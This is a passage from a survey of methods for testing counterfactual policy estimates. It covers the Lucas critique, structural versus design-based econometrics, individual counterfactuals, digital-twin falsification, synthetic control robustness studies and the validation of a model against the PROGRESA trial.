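A compartmental epidemic model works the same way, using equations for the spread of a disease. It divides the population into compartments, which in the simplest version are the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. Each day the number of new infections is β times the number of infected people times the susceptible share of the population, and a fraction γ of the infected recover. Modellers estimate some of these parameters by fitting the model to case counts. They calibrate others, meaning they set them from outside evidence such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. To simulate a lockdown that never happened, the analyst lowers β from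 a chosen date and runs the model again.

### Same fit, different answers

Suppose the ferry's fare has always been 4 and half of commuters take it. Any values in which a is four times b reproduce this share exactly, including a = 2 and b = 0.5, or a = 0 and b = 0, but each pair gives a different share at any other fare.

| a | b | Share at fare 4 (observed) | Share at fare 3 | Share at fare 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
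| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The record fits equally well whether the recommended fare cut to 2 would have gotten people out of their cars or wasted money. More data at the same fare would only establish more precisely that the share at 4 is one half. In *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, Canen and Ramsay (2023) formally define a model as identified if no two different parameter values produce the same distribution of observable data. This definition already assumes unlimited data, so sample size does not affect whether a model is identified.

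Some questions can be answered even when the parameters are not identified. Suppose the operator cares only about revenue, which is 2 per commuter at a fare of 4. Cutting the fare to 2 cannot raise revenue, whatever b is, because revenue would be only 2 per commuter even if everyone took the ferry. Cutting it to 3 could raise or lower revenue depending on b, since revenue per commuter would be 1.87 if b is 0.5 and 2.19 if b is 1.

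The epidemic model has the same problem. Suppose that early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow by 10% a day. The values β = 0.35 and γ = 0.25 produce this growth, and so do β = 0.20 and γ = 0.10. Now suppose a policy would cut contacts, and therefore β, by 40%. Infections would then shrink by 4% a day under the first pair of values but keep growing by 2% a day under the second. Calibration helps because evidence on how long people stay infectious can rule out one value of γ.

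Observing the ferry's share at a second fare can show whether commuters respond to price, but only if the analyst accounts for anything else that changed. If only the fare changed, rising to 6, the share would fall to 0.27 if b is 0.5 and stay at 0.50 if b is zero. But operators rarely change fares for no reason. Suppose b is 0.5, and the operator charges 6 in summer because good weather makes the ferry more attractive, raising a from 2 to 3. The share then stays at 0.50, and an analyst who doesn't allow for the weather will wrongly conclude that commuters don't care about price.

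Brathwaite and Walker (2017), in *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)*, argue that this mistake is common in transport planning. Planners need to know what people would do if someone set the fare, but their models usually estimate what people do at the fares they happen to face. These can differ a great deal, and predicting behaviour well at the fares people happen to face is no evidence of what they would do if someone set the fare. Yet at a 2017 workshop of travel modellers, one participant said that "A model that predicts successfully implies that we are accounting for causality." Brathwaite and Walker quote a 1973 work in which Moshe Ben-Akiva warned that a model could duplicate the data perfectly and still be useless for prediction if its behavioural assumptions were wrong. He thought that a model with the right assumptions would remain valid under radically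 different conditions. Brathwaite and Walker reply that the analyst must also know why people faced the fares and travel times they did.

### The Lucas critique

So far b has been a fixed number that the analyst may estimate wrongly. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that changing a policy can change the numbers in a model. The equations of a macroeconomic model summarize people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what it is sensible to expect, so the old equations stop describing behaviour and give the wrong answer even if the analyst estimated them perfectly.

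Lucas illustrated this with consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90% of what they regard as their lasting income, and judge that income partly from what they earned in recent years. An economist who watches them for long enough can fit an equation that predicts spending from present and past income. Suppose the government then pays everyone an extra 100. With plausible numbers (future income discounted by 5% a year, and each year's income given 70% of the weight of the year after it), the fitted equation predicts that people will spend about 30 of it in the first year. They will actually spend 90 if the government has announced that the payment will continue every year, and less than 5 if it has announced a single payment. The equation predicts 30 in both cases because it uses only present and past income, which the announcement doesn't change.

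Lucas's calculation for investment tax credits shows how large the error can be. If a machine costs 100, capital costs 14% a year and the machine loses 15% of its value each year, holding it for a year costs 29. A permanent 10% credit makes every machine a tenth cheaper, this year and next, so the yearly cost falls by 2.9. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays 90 now but the machine is still worth 85 next year, so the cost falls by 11.4. That gives the firm a much stronger reason to buy now. Firms that expect credits to come and go will also delay buying while they wait for the next one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas estimated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect found by the standard method, which treated every credit as permanent. In the most extreme case the ratio was about 7. Lucas expected somewhat smaller ratios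 in a model where firms adjust more slowly.

The best-known application is to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In Lucas's version, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose inflation averages 2%, and output is 1% above trend in years when inflation reaches 4%. A model fitted to this record implies that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output 1% above trend. But the gain disappears once businesses expect 4% inflation.

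Such a model can still forecast well. Forecasters in the 1970s re-estimated their equations often, and if an equation had recently predicted too high, they lowered its predictions by the average error. These adjustments help keep next quarter's forecast accurate but provide no information about the effects of a policy that nobody has adopted. Lucas therefore thought the models' short-term forecasting record was no evidence that their policy simulations were accurate.

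The relevant assumption is policy invariance. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict the effects of a rule that people know and understand, because people's expectations would then be predictable too. He saw little hope of doing so for one-off measures. This makes it harder to judge advisors, since much rejected advice concerns one-off measures. The effect of a short lockdown in September 2020, for example, would have depended partly on whether people believed it would end on time.

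The critique establishes that parameters can shift, but how much they shift is an empirical question for each policy. The critique also applies beyond economics. People who see hospitals filling up may stay at home without an order. If they do, an epidemic model that assumes normal levels of contact without a lockdown will overstate the lockdown's effect.

### Arguments for and against structure

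Structural economists responded to Lucas by building models on deeper parameters that describe preferences and technology, which a tax credit is less likely to alter. For example, they estimate how much people value spending now over spending later and derive spending from that, rather than estimating how spending follows past income. If the government announces a temporary payment, the people in the model take it into account and the predicted spending changes. But these models still assume that the policy doesn't change the deeper parameters. Willingness to follow restrictions, for instance, may look like a stable preference but fade after months of restrictions.

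The main attraction of such models is that they can be applied to policies, scales and populations that no experiment has covered. An experiment that randomly assigned ferry fares of 3 and 4 would measure the effect of that difference well, but would provide no direct evidence about a fare of 1 or a new bridge. A trial on a few hundred commuters would also miss that lowering the fare for everyone would reduce traffic and make driving more attractive. Attanasio and Blair add that it is risky to assume a policy's effect will carry over to a different population without knowing how the policy works.

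Theory can also reveal effects that a simple comparison misses. When Mexico began giving cash to poor families under its PROGRESA programme in 1997, some people feared that village shops would take part of the money by raising prices. The evaluation randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive the transfers, and early studies found no significant price differences between the two groups. Attanasio and Pastorino, whose work Attanasio and Blair describe, noticed that shops gave large discounts for buying in quantity, and built a model of how shops set them. The model predicted that the transfers would make the discounts steeper. The data confirmed that prices had risen for small purchases and fallen for large ones, which the average had hidden.

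Keane (2010), a structural economist, argues in *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics* that all econometric work relies heavily on prior assumptions, and that structural and atheoretic work differ mainly in how explicit they make them. Canen and Ramsay illustrate the point with a regression of a party's vote share on some characteristic of each district, such as average education. Researchers have read the resulting coefficient as a simple line of best fit, as the average effect of a policy that raises education, and as a measure of what educated voters prefer. Because the coefficient is the same under all three readings, only an assumption from outside the data can justify choosing one over another.

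The opposing, design-based position is that researchers should look for situations in which chance, or something close to it, determined who got the policy. Its best-known advocates are the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who in 2010 called the spread of such methods a "credibility revolution". Mao and Xu explain that design-based researchers mainly worry that structural models rest on strong and often unrealistic assumptions about causes and the shape of the equations.

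This objection is serious in the ferry example, because an analyst can state openly that a does not vary with the fare and still be wrong every summer. An operator who set each week's fare at random would not need the assumption. The average difference between cheap and expensive weeks would estimate the effect of the fare whatever the weather, and readers would not have to accept the logistic curve. Large structural models contain many assumptions of this sort, and a reader often can't tell which of them produced the result. Attanasio and Blair report that some supporters of experiments go further and doubt that researchers can recover the deep parameters at all when people select themselves into programmes and important variables go unrecorded. On this view, it is better to measure the effect itself, even without understanding what produces it.

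Whether a design-based or a structural estimate is more credible depends on how much the rejected option differs from anything already tried. An experiment deserves more weight than a model if it randomized a similar measure in a similar place. If nobody has tried anything similar, design-based researchers have no estimate, and the structural estimate relies on assumptions that no outcome has yet tested. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by checking a model against an experiment it was not fitted to, as they have done with PROGRESA and with school choice in Boston.

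### One case is harder than an average

Even if we knew a policy's average effect exactly, we would still not know what it would have done in a particular case. Suppose a large randomized trial finds that half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. Both explanations predict the same trial results, however large the trial. But a patient who took the drug and survived would have survived without it under the first explanation and died without it under the second.

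Suppose instead that 70% of patients survive with the drug and 50% without it. If we assume the drug never kills anyone, then 50 of every 70 survivors who took it would have lived anyway, and the probability that the drug saved a given survivor is 20/70, or 29%. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Without it, the trial results are consistent with any probability from 29% to 71%. Courts face the same kind of question in malpractice cases, where the patient must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake.

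*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extends the problem to more than two outcomes. In its example, an action leads to one of four states with known probabilities, and a different action would have changed those probabilities. The medical labels here are added for illustration.

| State afterwards | Probability under the treatment given | Probability under the alternative |
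| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Dies | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Stays in intensive care | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3. Moves to a ward | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4. Goes home | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A patient's next state can be modelled as a random draw of a number between 0 and 1. The four states occupy successive stretches of that range, each as long as its probability. A patient who stayed in intensive care must have drawn a number between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the alternative treatment, the stretches have different lengths, and the same draw falls in the stretch for moving to a ward. But the order of the stretches was arbitrary. If going home comes before moving to a ward, the patient goes home with the same draw. Both orderings match every probability in the table, so no experiment can distinguish them.

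The first version is also odd because it moves this patient from intensive care to a ward, even though the alternative treatment makes moving to a ward less likely and leaves the chance of staying in intensive care unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with a condition they call counterfactual stability. A patient can switch from the observed state to another only if the alternative treatment multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. Here the factor is 1 for staying in intensive care, 0.83 for moving to a ward and 2.5 for going home, so this patient would have either stayed in intensive care or gone home.

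Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. Each state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the state with the highest score occurs. This procedure reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To find a counterfactual, the analyst draws many sets of random numbers that would have led to the observed state, keeps them fixed, substitutes the probabilities for the other treatment, and sees which state now has the highest score for each set. For the patient in the example, this gives a 77% chance of staying in intensive care and a 23% chance of going home.

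The same patient therefore has three different counterfactuals: a ward, home, or most likely no change. Counterfactual stability is a reason to prefer the third, but it is a judgement about what seems sensible. Oberst and Sontag state that data cannot distinguish their model from any other that matches the probabilities.

If the probabilities are right, all such models give the same average counterfactual outcome and differ only in how they divide the total among patients. An advisor's average record over many similar decisions can therefore be better established than their credit for any one decision.

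Oberst and Sontag use individual counterfactuals to find faults in a model. They built a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with four vital signs and three treatments. Simulated physicians with complete information about their patients treated 1,000 of them nearly optimally. The researchers then hid each patient's glucose level and whether they had diabetes, trained a model on the remaining records, and used it to find a new decision rule. The new rule appeared better than the physicians, both in the trained model and under a standard statistical method that reweights the recorded cases. But when the researchers ran the rule in the original simulator, it did much worse.

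The individual counterfactuals were as optimistic as the average scores, but a reviewer could use them to choose which cases to check. In about 10% of the cases, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new rule would have saved them. In one such case, the patient's full record showed dangerously low glucose at the time when the new rule would have stopped treatment. The model had no glucose data, so it had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and the other three vital signs are normal. A doctor reading the charts could catch this mistake, which the average scores did not show.

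### Refuting a simulator without being able to certify it

Engineers and doctors increasingly use simulators called digital twins, which predict how a particular real-world process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to different actions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) ask what can be learned about these twins from ordinary records. They call a twin correct if it predicts the right distribution of outcomes for every possible sequence of actions. This standard is enough for planning, though it doesn't require the twin to predict each individual case correctly.

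Even by this standard, no one can certify a twin from records alone, because the records lack the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive. Certification is possible if doctors chose treatments at random or based only on information in the records. The usual worry is that doctors also respond to things nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looks.

Records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 patients received a drug and 72 of them survived. If all 100 had received it, between 72 and 92 would have survived, depending on how many of the other 20 lived. The same reasoning ruled out a rise in the ferry's revenue at a fare of 2. A twin that predicts 60 survivors is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat. Predictions of 75 and 85 are both consistent with the records, although at most one can be right.

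The range is as wide as the share of patients who did not get the drug. If only 5 of the 100 had received it and 4 had survived, the range would run from 4 to 99, and hardly any twin would fail the test. The test is weakest for actions that people rarely took, and it cannot refute any twin for an action that nobody in the records took.

The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1990. They are too wide for most treatments that last several hours, because few patients receive the same sequence of doses. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by also grouping patients by their condition during treatment. Doctors who see similar readings often choose similar next doses, so a larger share of each group follows the same sequence. When a patient's treatment departs from the sequence, the method uses only their readings up to that point.

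Researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The records covered the first four hours of care, with 25 possible combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs each hour. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses that would hold if Pulse were correct, and tested these on the rest. They set the tests so that the chance of wrongly rejecting even one hypothesis was at most 5%.

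Pulse failed on 10 of the 14 bodily quantities examined. Its values were consistently too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. For chloride, 24 of 94 hypotheses failed, compared with 1 of 46 under Manski's original bounds. Developers can use these results to see what to fix, and doctors can use them to see which outputs to distrust. Pulse may still be wrong on the other four quantities, since a quantity can pass just because the bounds are wide.

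Simply comparing the simulator's output with the average among patients who received the treatment can mislead. In one comparison of blood bicarbonate levels, the test rejected Pulse even though its output was close to the patients' average, and in another it did not reject Pulse even though the gap was larger. This can happen when most patients in a group received the treatment, because the bounds are then narrow and a small gap is enough to refute the simulator. Where few received it, a large gap may only reflect which patients the doctors chose to treat.

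Cornish and colleagues assume that the simulated process does not change between the test and the simulator's use. This is reasonable for the chemistry of blood over a few years. It is much less safe for an economy or an epidemic because, as Lucas argued, a new policy can change how people behave. A simulator of either could pass every test on past records and still be wrong once someone acted on its predictions.

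## Tests of synthetic control where the true effect is known

Theory gives the conditions under which a synthetic control should be accurate, but not the size of its errors in ordinary use. To measure those errors, researchers apply the method where they already know the true effect. They either simulate data with an effect built in, or use real data for a place or date where no policy began and the effect should therefore be zero.

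Researchers can repeat a simulation thousands of times to separate systematic bias from chance, and they can change one feature at a time to find the cause of an error. But they design the simulated world themselves, and the results apply outside it only to the extent that the real world resembles it.

Placebo studies use real data, so they include the recessions and measurement errors that a simulation may leave out. The true effect in these studies is zero, but the error would be the same for a constant effect of any size, because the weights depend only on data from before the policy. The main drawback is the small number of independent cases. For example, twenty placebo dates in one country's history share most of their data.

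Both designs usually test the estimate of what would happen without a measure. Placebo runs on years when no one acted provide no evidence of how a country that refused to act would have responded to the measure.

### A simulation modelled on Alaska

Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on its mineral revenues, and researchers have used synthetic control to estimate the dividend's effects on crime and work. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) based a simulation on this case in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*. They fitted models to US survey data for 1977–86 and generated artificial states with 50 years of data before the dividend and 50 after. The outcome was the share of people working part-time, which averaged 8.4% in the real Alaska. They added about 1.7 percentage points to this share in the artificial Alaska from year 50 onwards, so an accurate estimate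 of the effect should be about 1.7 points.

They created four versions of the states' populations, ranging from one with no lasting differences between states to one in which every state had its own lasting differences, which is closest to the real data. They combined each version with two models of the outcome, the factor model that Abadie and colleagues assumed and an autoregressive linear model, which resembles an ordinary regression. This gave eight scenarios, each with 1,000 datasets. They tested four families of method on these datasets: standard, augmented and generalized synthetic control, and Bayesian structural time series, which forecasts the treated state's outcome from its own trend and from data on the other states.

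The two most popular software packages for the standard method set V, the importance of each predictor, differently. The R package searches for the V that gives the best pre-treatment fit. The Stata package by default takes V from a regression, giving more importance to predictors with larger coefficients. The choice made little difference when the states were alike, but Stata's default had substantially larger errors than R's when every state had its own lasting differences. Augmented synthetic control did at least as well as R's default in nearly every scenario.

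Analysts also normally leave out one racial category, because the shares of a state's population that are white, black and of other races sum to 100%. The choice of category doesn't affect a regression's predictions, but it can affect a synthetic control by changing V. Suppose the average outcome is 10, 1 and −5 in three groups, and some other predictor has a coefficient of 10. If the analyst leaves out the third group, the coefficients on the other two are 15 and 6. V depends on squared coefficients, so the other predictor gets 100/(100 + 225 + 36), or 28% of the importance. It would get 46% if the analyst left out the second group and 25% if they left out the first.

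With three categories of race, four of education and five of industry, there are 60 possible choices. Pickett and colleagues tried all of them on every dataset. When the states had no lasting differences, the standard deviation of the 60 estimates was just over 5% of the outcome's own standard deviation. In the worst scenario it was 35% with R's default and 55% with Stata's. The highest and lowest estimates differed by more than these amounts. Augmented synthetic control was less sensitive, though its spread exceeded 15% in some scenarios. With short pre-treatment records, it often did worse than the standard method.

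In the standard method, including covariates, meaning background characteristics such as education and wages, improved the pre-treatment fit in 64% of cases and substantially reduced bias in those cases. In the other 36%, leaving them out gave a better fit but reduced bias only slightly. An analyst who doesn't know which case applies therefore has more to gain than to lose by including them, although some researchers leave them out because they think a close match on past outcomes makes them unnecessary. The advantage of including them was small when only 5 or 20 years of data preceded the dividend.

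These simulations favored synthetic control in some ways, since states with similar populations always had similar outcomes and the relationships were linear. Pickett and colleagues do not claim that the scenarios are representative of real applications. The results show that seemingly harmless choices can matter a great deal, but they do not show how often this happens.

### When a perfect fit is luck

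Pickett and colleagues use an extreme example to explain how a close fit can mislead. Suppose that, without any policy, the treated unit's outcome each year is 1 plus random noise, while every donor's is 0 plus the same kind of noise. The analyst has only one year of pre-policy data. With enough donors, some weighted average of them will almost certainly match the treated unit exactly, but it will rely on donors that happened to have a good year.

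That luck doesn't last, so in later years the chosen donors average 0 again while the treated unit still averages 1. The analyst then reports an effect of 1 when the true effect is 0. This is overfitting, which means matching noise in the data instead of lasting differences between units.

A longer record makes such luck rarer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about one donor in six will have noise above 1 in any given year, but only about one in 10,000 will have it five years in a row. This is why the bias bound of Abadie and colleagues shrinks as the record lengthens.

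In the Alaska simulation, poor fit was often a weak indicator of bias, even with 50 years of data. Pickett and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between poor fit and bias, which would be 1 if worse-fitting datasets always had larger bias. In one scenario it was 0.45 for the standard method with covariates but only 0.04 for generalized synthetic control. It was close to zero for many combinations of method and scenario, and negative for some.

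They also ranked nine versions of the methods by fit on each dataset, as an analyst might to choose one. The best-fitting version was most often the least biased of the nine, but the third most common result was that it was the most biased. The second-best-fitting version was the least biased more often, and the most biased much less often. The three best-fitting versions had nearly the same bias on average, so the danger in choosing by fit is occasionally picking a version with a large bias.

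A poor fit is still a good reason to reject an estimate, but a very close fit does little to justify preferring one estimate to another, especially when the analyst has adjusted the model to get that fit. Some published studies have dropped early years because the fit improved without them. Pickett and colleagues suggest treating the poor fit in those years as a failed placebo test, since the model could not reproduce years in which there was no policy.

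### Searching for a significant result

An analyst who can choose among many reasonable versions of a model can pick the one with the most striking result. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) measured how far synthetic control allows this. They varied only which past outcomes served as predictors, using seven options: all of them, the first three-quarters of them, the first half, those from odd-numbered periods, those from even-numbered periods, their average, or only the first, middle and last values.

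The simulations used 10,000 datasets with 20 units and no true effect, and applied the usual placebo test at the 5% level. Each of the seven options alone gave a false positive 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them did was 14% with 12 pre-treatment periods and still 13% with 400. It would have been 5% if the options always agreed and 30% if they were independent.

Most of the problem with long records came from two options, matching on the average and matching on the three single values. In this simulation only one donor shared the treated unit's trend, so it should have received all the weight. Matching on the average put 81% of the weight on the wrong donors, however long the record was. Matching on every past outcome put 22.5% of the weight on the wrong donors with 12 periods and 9% with 400. When Ferman and colleagues excluded the average and the three single values, the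 false-positive rate fell to 11% with 12 periods and 8% with 400.

In the Alaska results, the standard method used its default of matching on the pre-treatment average, which was the worst of the seven options in this comparison. Some of its errors might have been smaller if Pickett and colleagues had matched on yearly outcomes.

Ferman and colleagues then used real wages and employment rates in US states from 1979 to 2014, assigning an imaginary policy to a randomly chosen state. They allowed only options with a good fit. With 12 years of data before the policy, the chance that at least one of these options gave a false positive at the 5% level was between 13% and 26%, depending on the outcome measured.

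Requiring a good fit can make false positives more likely. An analyst who proceeds only when the treated unit fits closely selects cases in which its error before the policy is close to zero. The placebo test's ratio has that error as its denominator, so the treated unit's ratio becomes large. The placebo units don't have to meet the same requirement, so comparing their ratios with the treated unit's is unfair.

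The choice matters more in some published cases than in others. Ferman and colleagues reanalysed a study of oil and gas discoveries, using each of the seven options with and without covariates. Equatorial Guinea's result was significant at the 5% level in all 14 versions. Ecuador's p-value was 0.077 in two versions, low enough to report an effect at the 10% level, and between 0.23 and 0.77 in the other 12. The original study used neither of those two versions, and Ferman and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of researchers searching for favourable versions.

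California's tobacco programme falls in between. The versions that fitted well gave reductions of similar size, but California ranked first of 39 states in only three of the 14 versions, second in two and third in nine. Ranking third gives a p-value of 0.077, compared with the published 0.026 for ranking first. The estimated fall in cigarette sales is therefore more robust than the claim that no other state had so extreme a result.

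One remedy is to average the test statistic over several versions for each unit and then rank the averages, which gives a single test. Ferman and colleagues used only the versions that fitted well and obtained p-values of 0.031 for Equatorial Guinea, 0.308 for Ecuador and 0.077 for California. Requiring significance in every version would be too strict, since in simulations with no true effect, that test found one less than 1% of the time instead of 5%.

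### Seven estimates of the cost of Brexit

Analysts must also choose among the newer variants of synthetic control. *On the use of synthetic difference-in-differences approach with (-out) covariates* (De Brabander, Juodis and Miyazato Szini, 2025) compared several of them on the British vote to leave the European Union in June 2016. An earlier study using synthetic control estimated that the vote had cost 2.4% of UK GDP by the end of 2018.

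De Brabander and colleagues applied seven estimators to quarterly GDP for the UK and 23 donor countries. Three of them are versions of synthetic difference-in-differences that differ only in which quarters after the Brexit vote the dataset contains. Demeaned synthetic control allows a constant gap between the UK and its donors, and MASC blends synthetic control with matching to the most similar countries. They then applied the estimators as if the vote had happened in each of 20 quarters from 2010 to 2014, when the true effect should be zero. The published results below come from *Seven estimators on Brexit, and a placebo test between them*, the documentation of mlsynth, a software package that closely reproduced all of them.

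| Estimator | Loss by end of 2018 (% of GDP) | Loss by end of 2019 (% of GDP) | Typical placebo error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard synthetic control | 3.06 | 4.20 | 0.89 |
| Demeaned synthetic control | 2.98 | 4.12 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences, data end one quarter after the vote | 2.76 | 3.89 | 0.67 |
| Same, data run to the reported quarter | 2.79 | 3.92 | 1.34 |
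| Same, pre-vote data plus the reported quarter only | 2.79 | 3.92 | 1.34 |
| MASC | 2.73 | 3.83 | 0.80 |
| Augmented synthetic control | 3.04 | 4.19 | 0.86 |

All seven estimates of the loss are above the earlier 2.4%, and they differ by only about a third of a percentage point for 2018. This agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of formula, but all seven use the same donors. If something else had slowed the British economy after 2016, or if Brexit had also harmed the donors, all seven could be wrong.

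The ranking of the placebo errors partly reflects how long after the placebo date each was measured. De Brabander and colleagues measured the two errors of 1.34% after four quarters and the other five after one. The estimated loss of 3% at the end of 2018 is for ten quarters after the vote, so a typical error of 0.9% after one quarter doesn't establish how far off that estimate might be.

De Brabander and colleagues also ran a simulation with no true effect, in which a common factor influenced some countries more than others. As the factor grew stronger, the standard method's bias rose about five times as much as that of demeaned synthetic control or synthetic difference-in-differences. But according to mlsynth, the code behind the published tables uses a factor proportional to 1 − 1/t, where t is the period number. It is almost flat after the first few periods, so it creates a nearly constant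 gap between countries, which these two methods remove.

Spruk's simulation modelled on Iran gave the opposite ranking, with synthetic difference-in-differences more biased than the standard method. In that simulation, the treated unit depended on oil more than any donor did, and the trend in the oil price changed after the measure. In the Brexit simulation, the treated unit's sensitivity to the factor was within the donors' range. A method's success in one simulation therefore supports using it only in cases that resemble that simulation.

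### Placebo tests with few donors

With 17 units, the usual placebo test cannot be significant at the 5% level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or 0.059. Some researchers instead claim significance whenever the treated unit ranks first, but that gives a false-positive rate of 5.9%.

Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, propose a finer test. The analyst takes the treated unit and two others, builds a synthetic version of each from the remaining units, and checks which of the three has the largest ratio of error after the policy to error before it. The analyst repeats this for every possible pair of other units. The p-value is the share of these comparisons in which the treated unit does not have the largest ratio. There are 120 comparisons with 17 units and 703 with California's 39, so the p-value can take many more values.

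The extra matches reuse the same 17 units, so they provide less evidence than 120 separate comparisons would. Lei and Sudijono prove that if the treated unit is chosen at random, the false-positive rate at the 5% level is at most 1/17, which is no better than the guarantee from requiring the treated unit to rank first. In practice the rate can be lower, because on many datasets no unit wins enough matches to give a false positive.

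The new test was tried on cigarette sales in random sets of 30 states, excluding California, with an artificial effect added to one state. At the 2% level, where the usual test can't detect any effect with 30 units, the new test kept the false positive rate below 2% and often detected large effects. At the 5% level, it detected effects more often than the usual test at every effect size tried.

For California, the refined p-value is 0.024, close to the original 0.026. Lei and Sudijono also relaxed the assumption that all states were equally likely to adopt the programme. The result could lose significance at the 5% level if some states' chances were about 1.4 times the average and others' were correspondingly lower. They call the result robust to moderate confounding, but the margin seems narrow for a measure that California's voters passed, since some states were presumably several times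 more likely than others to pass one. The refined test helps when donors are few, but it can't correct for how the treated unit came to be treated or for a search among specifications.

### What the original guidance already said

Defenders of synthetic control can fairly reply that these are mostly faults in how people use it. As Pickett and colleagues acknowledge, Abadie and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the choice of V affects the size of the error and advised against using the method when the fit is poor. In his 2021 guide, Abadie warned that a short, noisy record can produce a close match by overfitting, and recommended backdating the policy and dropping donors one at a time.

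But Abadie and colleagues' guidance leaves many decisions open, including which past outcomes to use as predictors and how close the fit must be. Even the recommended checks are hard to interpret consistently. In *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020), researchers backdated the policy for every control unit in the California and German studies and judged by eye whether the check gave the right warning. When they repeated the exercise six months later, they could not reproduce their own error rates. Calculating the placebo errors, as in the Brexit study, at least removes the inconsistency that comes from judging by eye.

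The tests provide good evidence for matching on many past outcomes instead of their average, and for avoiding Stata's default V. Including all the categories avoids an arbitrary choice among them. Advice on covariates is less settled, because they do not affect the standard method's weights once every past outcome is a predictor. Pickett and colleagues suggest reporting results both ways.

The surest protection against specification searching is to fix the donors, predictors and method before seeing any results. Ferman and colleagues note that this is often impossible in academic studies, which usually begin after the outcomes are public. But an institution that wants to judge its advisors can record these choices on the day it accepts or rejects their advice.

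## Model predictions compared with randomized experiments and later events

Placebo tests provide little evidence about what a rejected action would have done. The most direct way to check an estimate of its effect is to record the estimate before anyone takes the action, then compare it with the outcome once someone does.

A randomized trial is the best setting for testing a model's predictions, because the control group experiences the same outside events as the group that gets the policy. If a government adopts a policy without a trial, researchers can still compare a forecast with the outcome, but the outcome also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime.

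Economists have compared model forecasts with later outcomes since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden and colleagues surveyed San Francisco commuters before the BART rail system opened, forecast how they would travel, and later checked the forecasts against what happened. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, list a handful of other tests, including forecasts of how workers would respond to a retirement bonus and how tenants would respond to a housing subsidy. The list is short given how widely structural models are used. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, write that supporters and critics of structural models agree that there are few systematic evaluations of the models' counterfactual predictions.

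### Predicting a subsidy that no family had received

The best-known test uses the village-level trial of PROGRESA, Mexico's cash programme for poor families. Most of the money depended on children attending at least 85% of school days. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in the third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in the ninth. The average family's total transfer was about a quarter of its income.

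Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the programme's effect using only data on families who had not received its subsidy. They fitted their model to data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and from the treatment villages in 1997, before payments began, and held out the treatment villages' 1998 data.

School was already free, so the data contained no differences in its price from which to estimate how families would respond to a lower one. But children who went to school gave up wages, and those wages varied. Suppose a family has income y, its child could earn w, and s is 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. The family can spend y + w(1 − s). A subsidy τ for attending school changes this to

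y + w(1 − s) + τs = (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s)

A family offered a schooling subsidy has the same budget as an unsubsidized family with a higher income and a lower child wage. Suppose a family with an income of 1,000 and a child who could earn 500 is offered 200 for schooling. It will have 1,200 if the child studies and 1,500 if the child works. A family with no subsidy, an income of 1,200 and a child who could earn 300 faces the same choice. Analysts can therefore use the second family's behaviour to predict the first family's.

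The two families are no longer equivalent if the child can also stay at home, because the subsidized family would then have 1,000 and its stand-in would have 1,200. Many Mexican teenagers, especially girls, neither worked for pay nor went to school, so Todd and Wolpin had to assume a mathematical form for families' preferences. In their full model, a couple decides each year whether to try for another child and how each existing child will spend the year, taking the future into account. The model includes three types of household that differ in ways the researchers cannot observe. They estimated the model only for landless families.

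The table compares the model's predictions with the held-out data. Attendance is in per cent and effects are in percentage points.

| Children | Attendance with subsidy, actual | Attendance with subsidy, predicted | Effect in the trial | Predicted effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
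| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4 | 72.3 | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6 | 72.9 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
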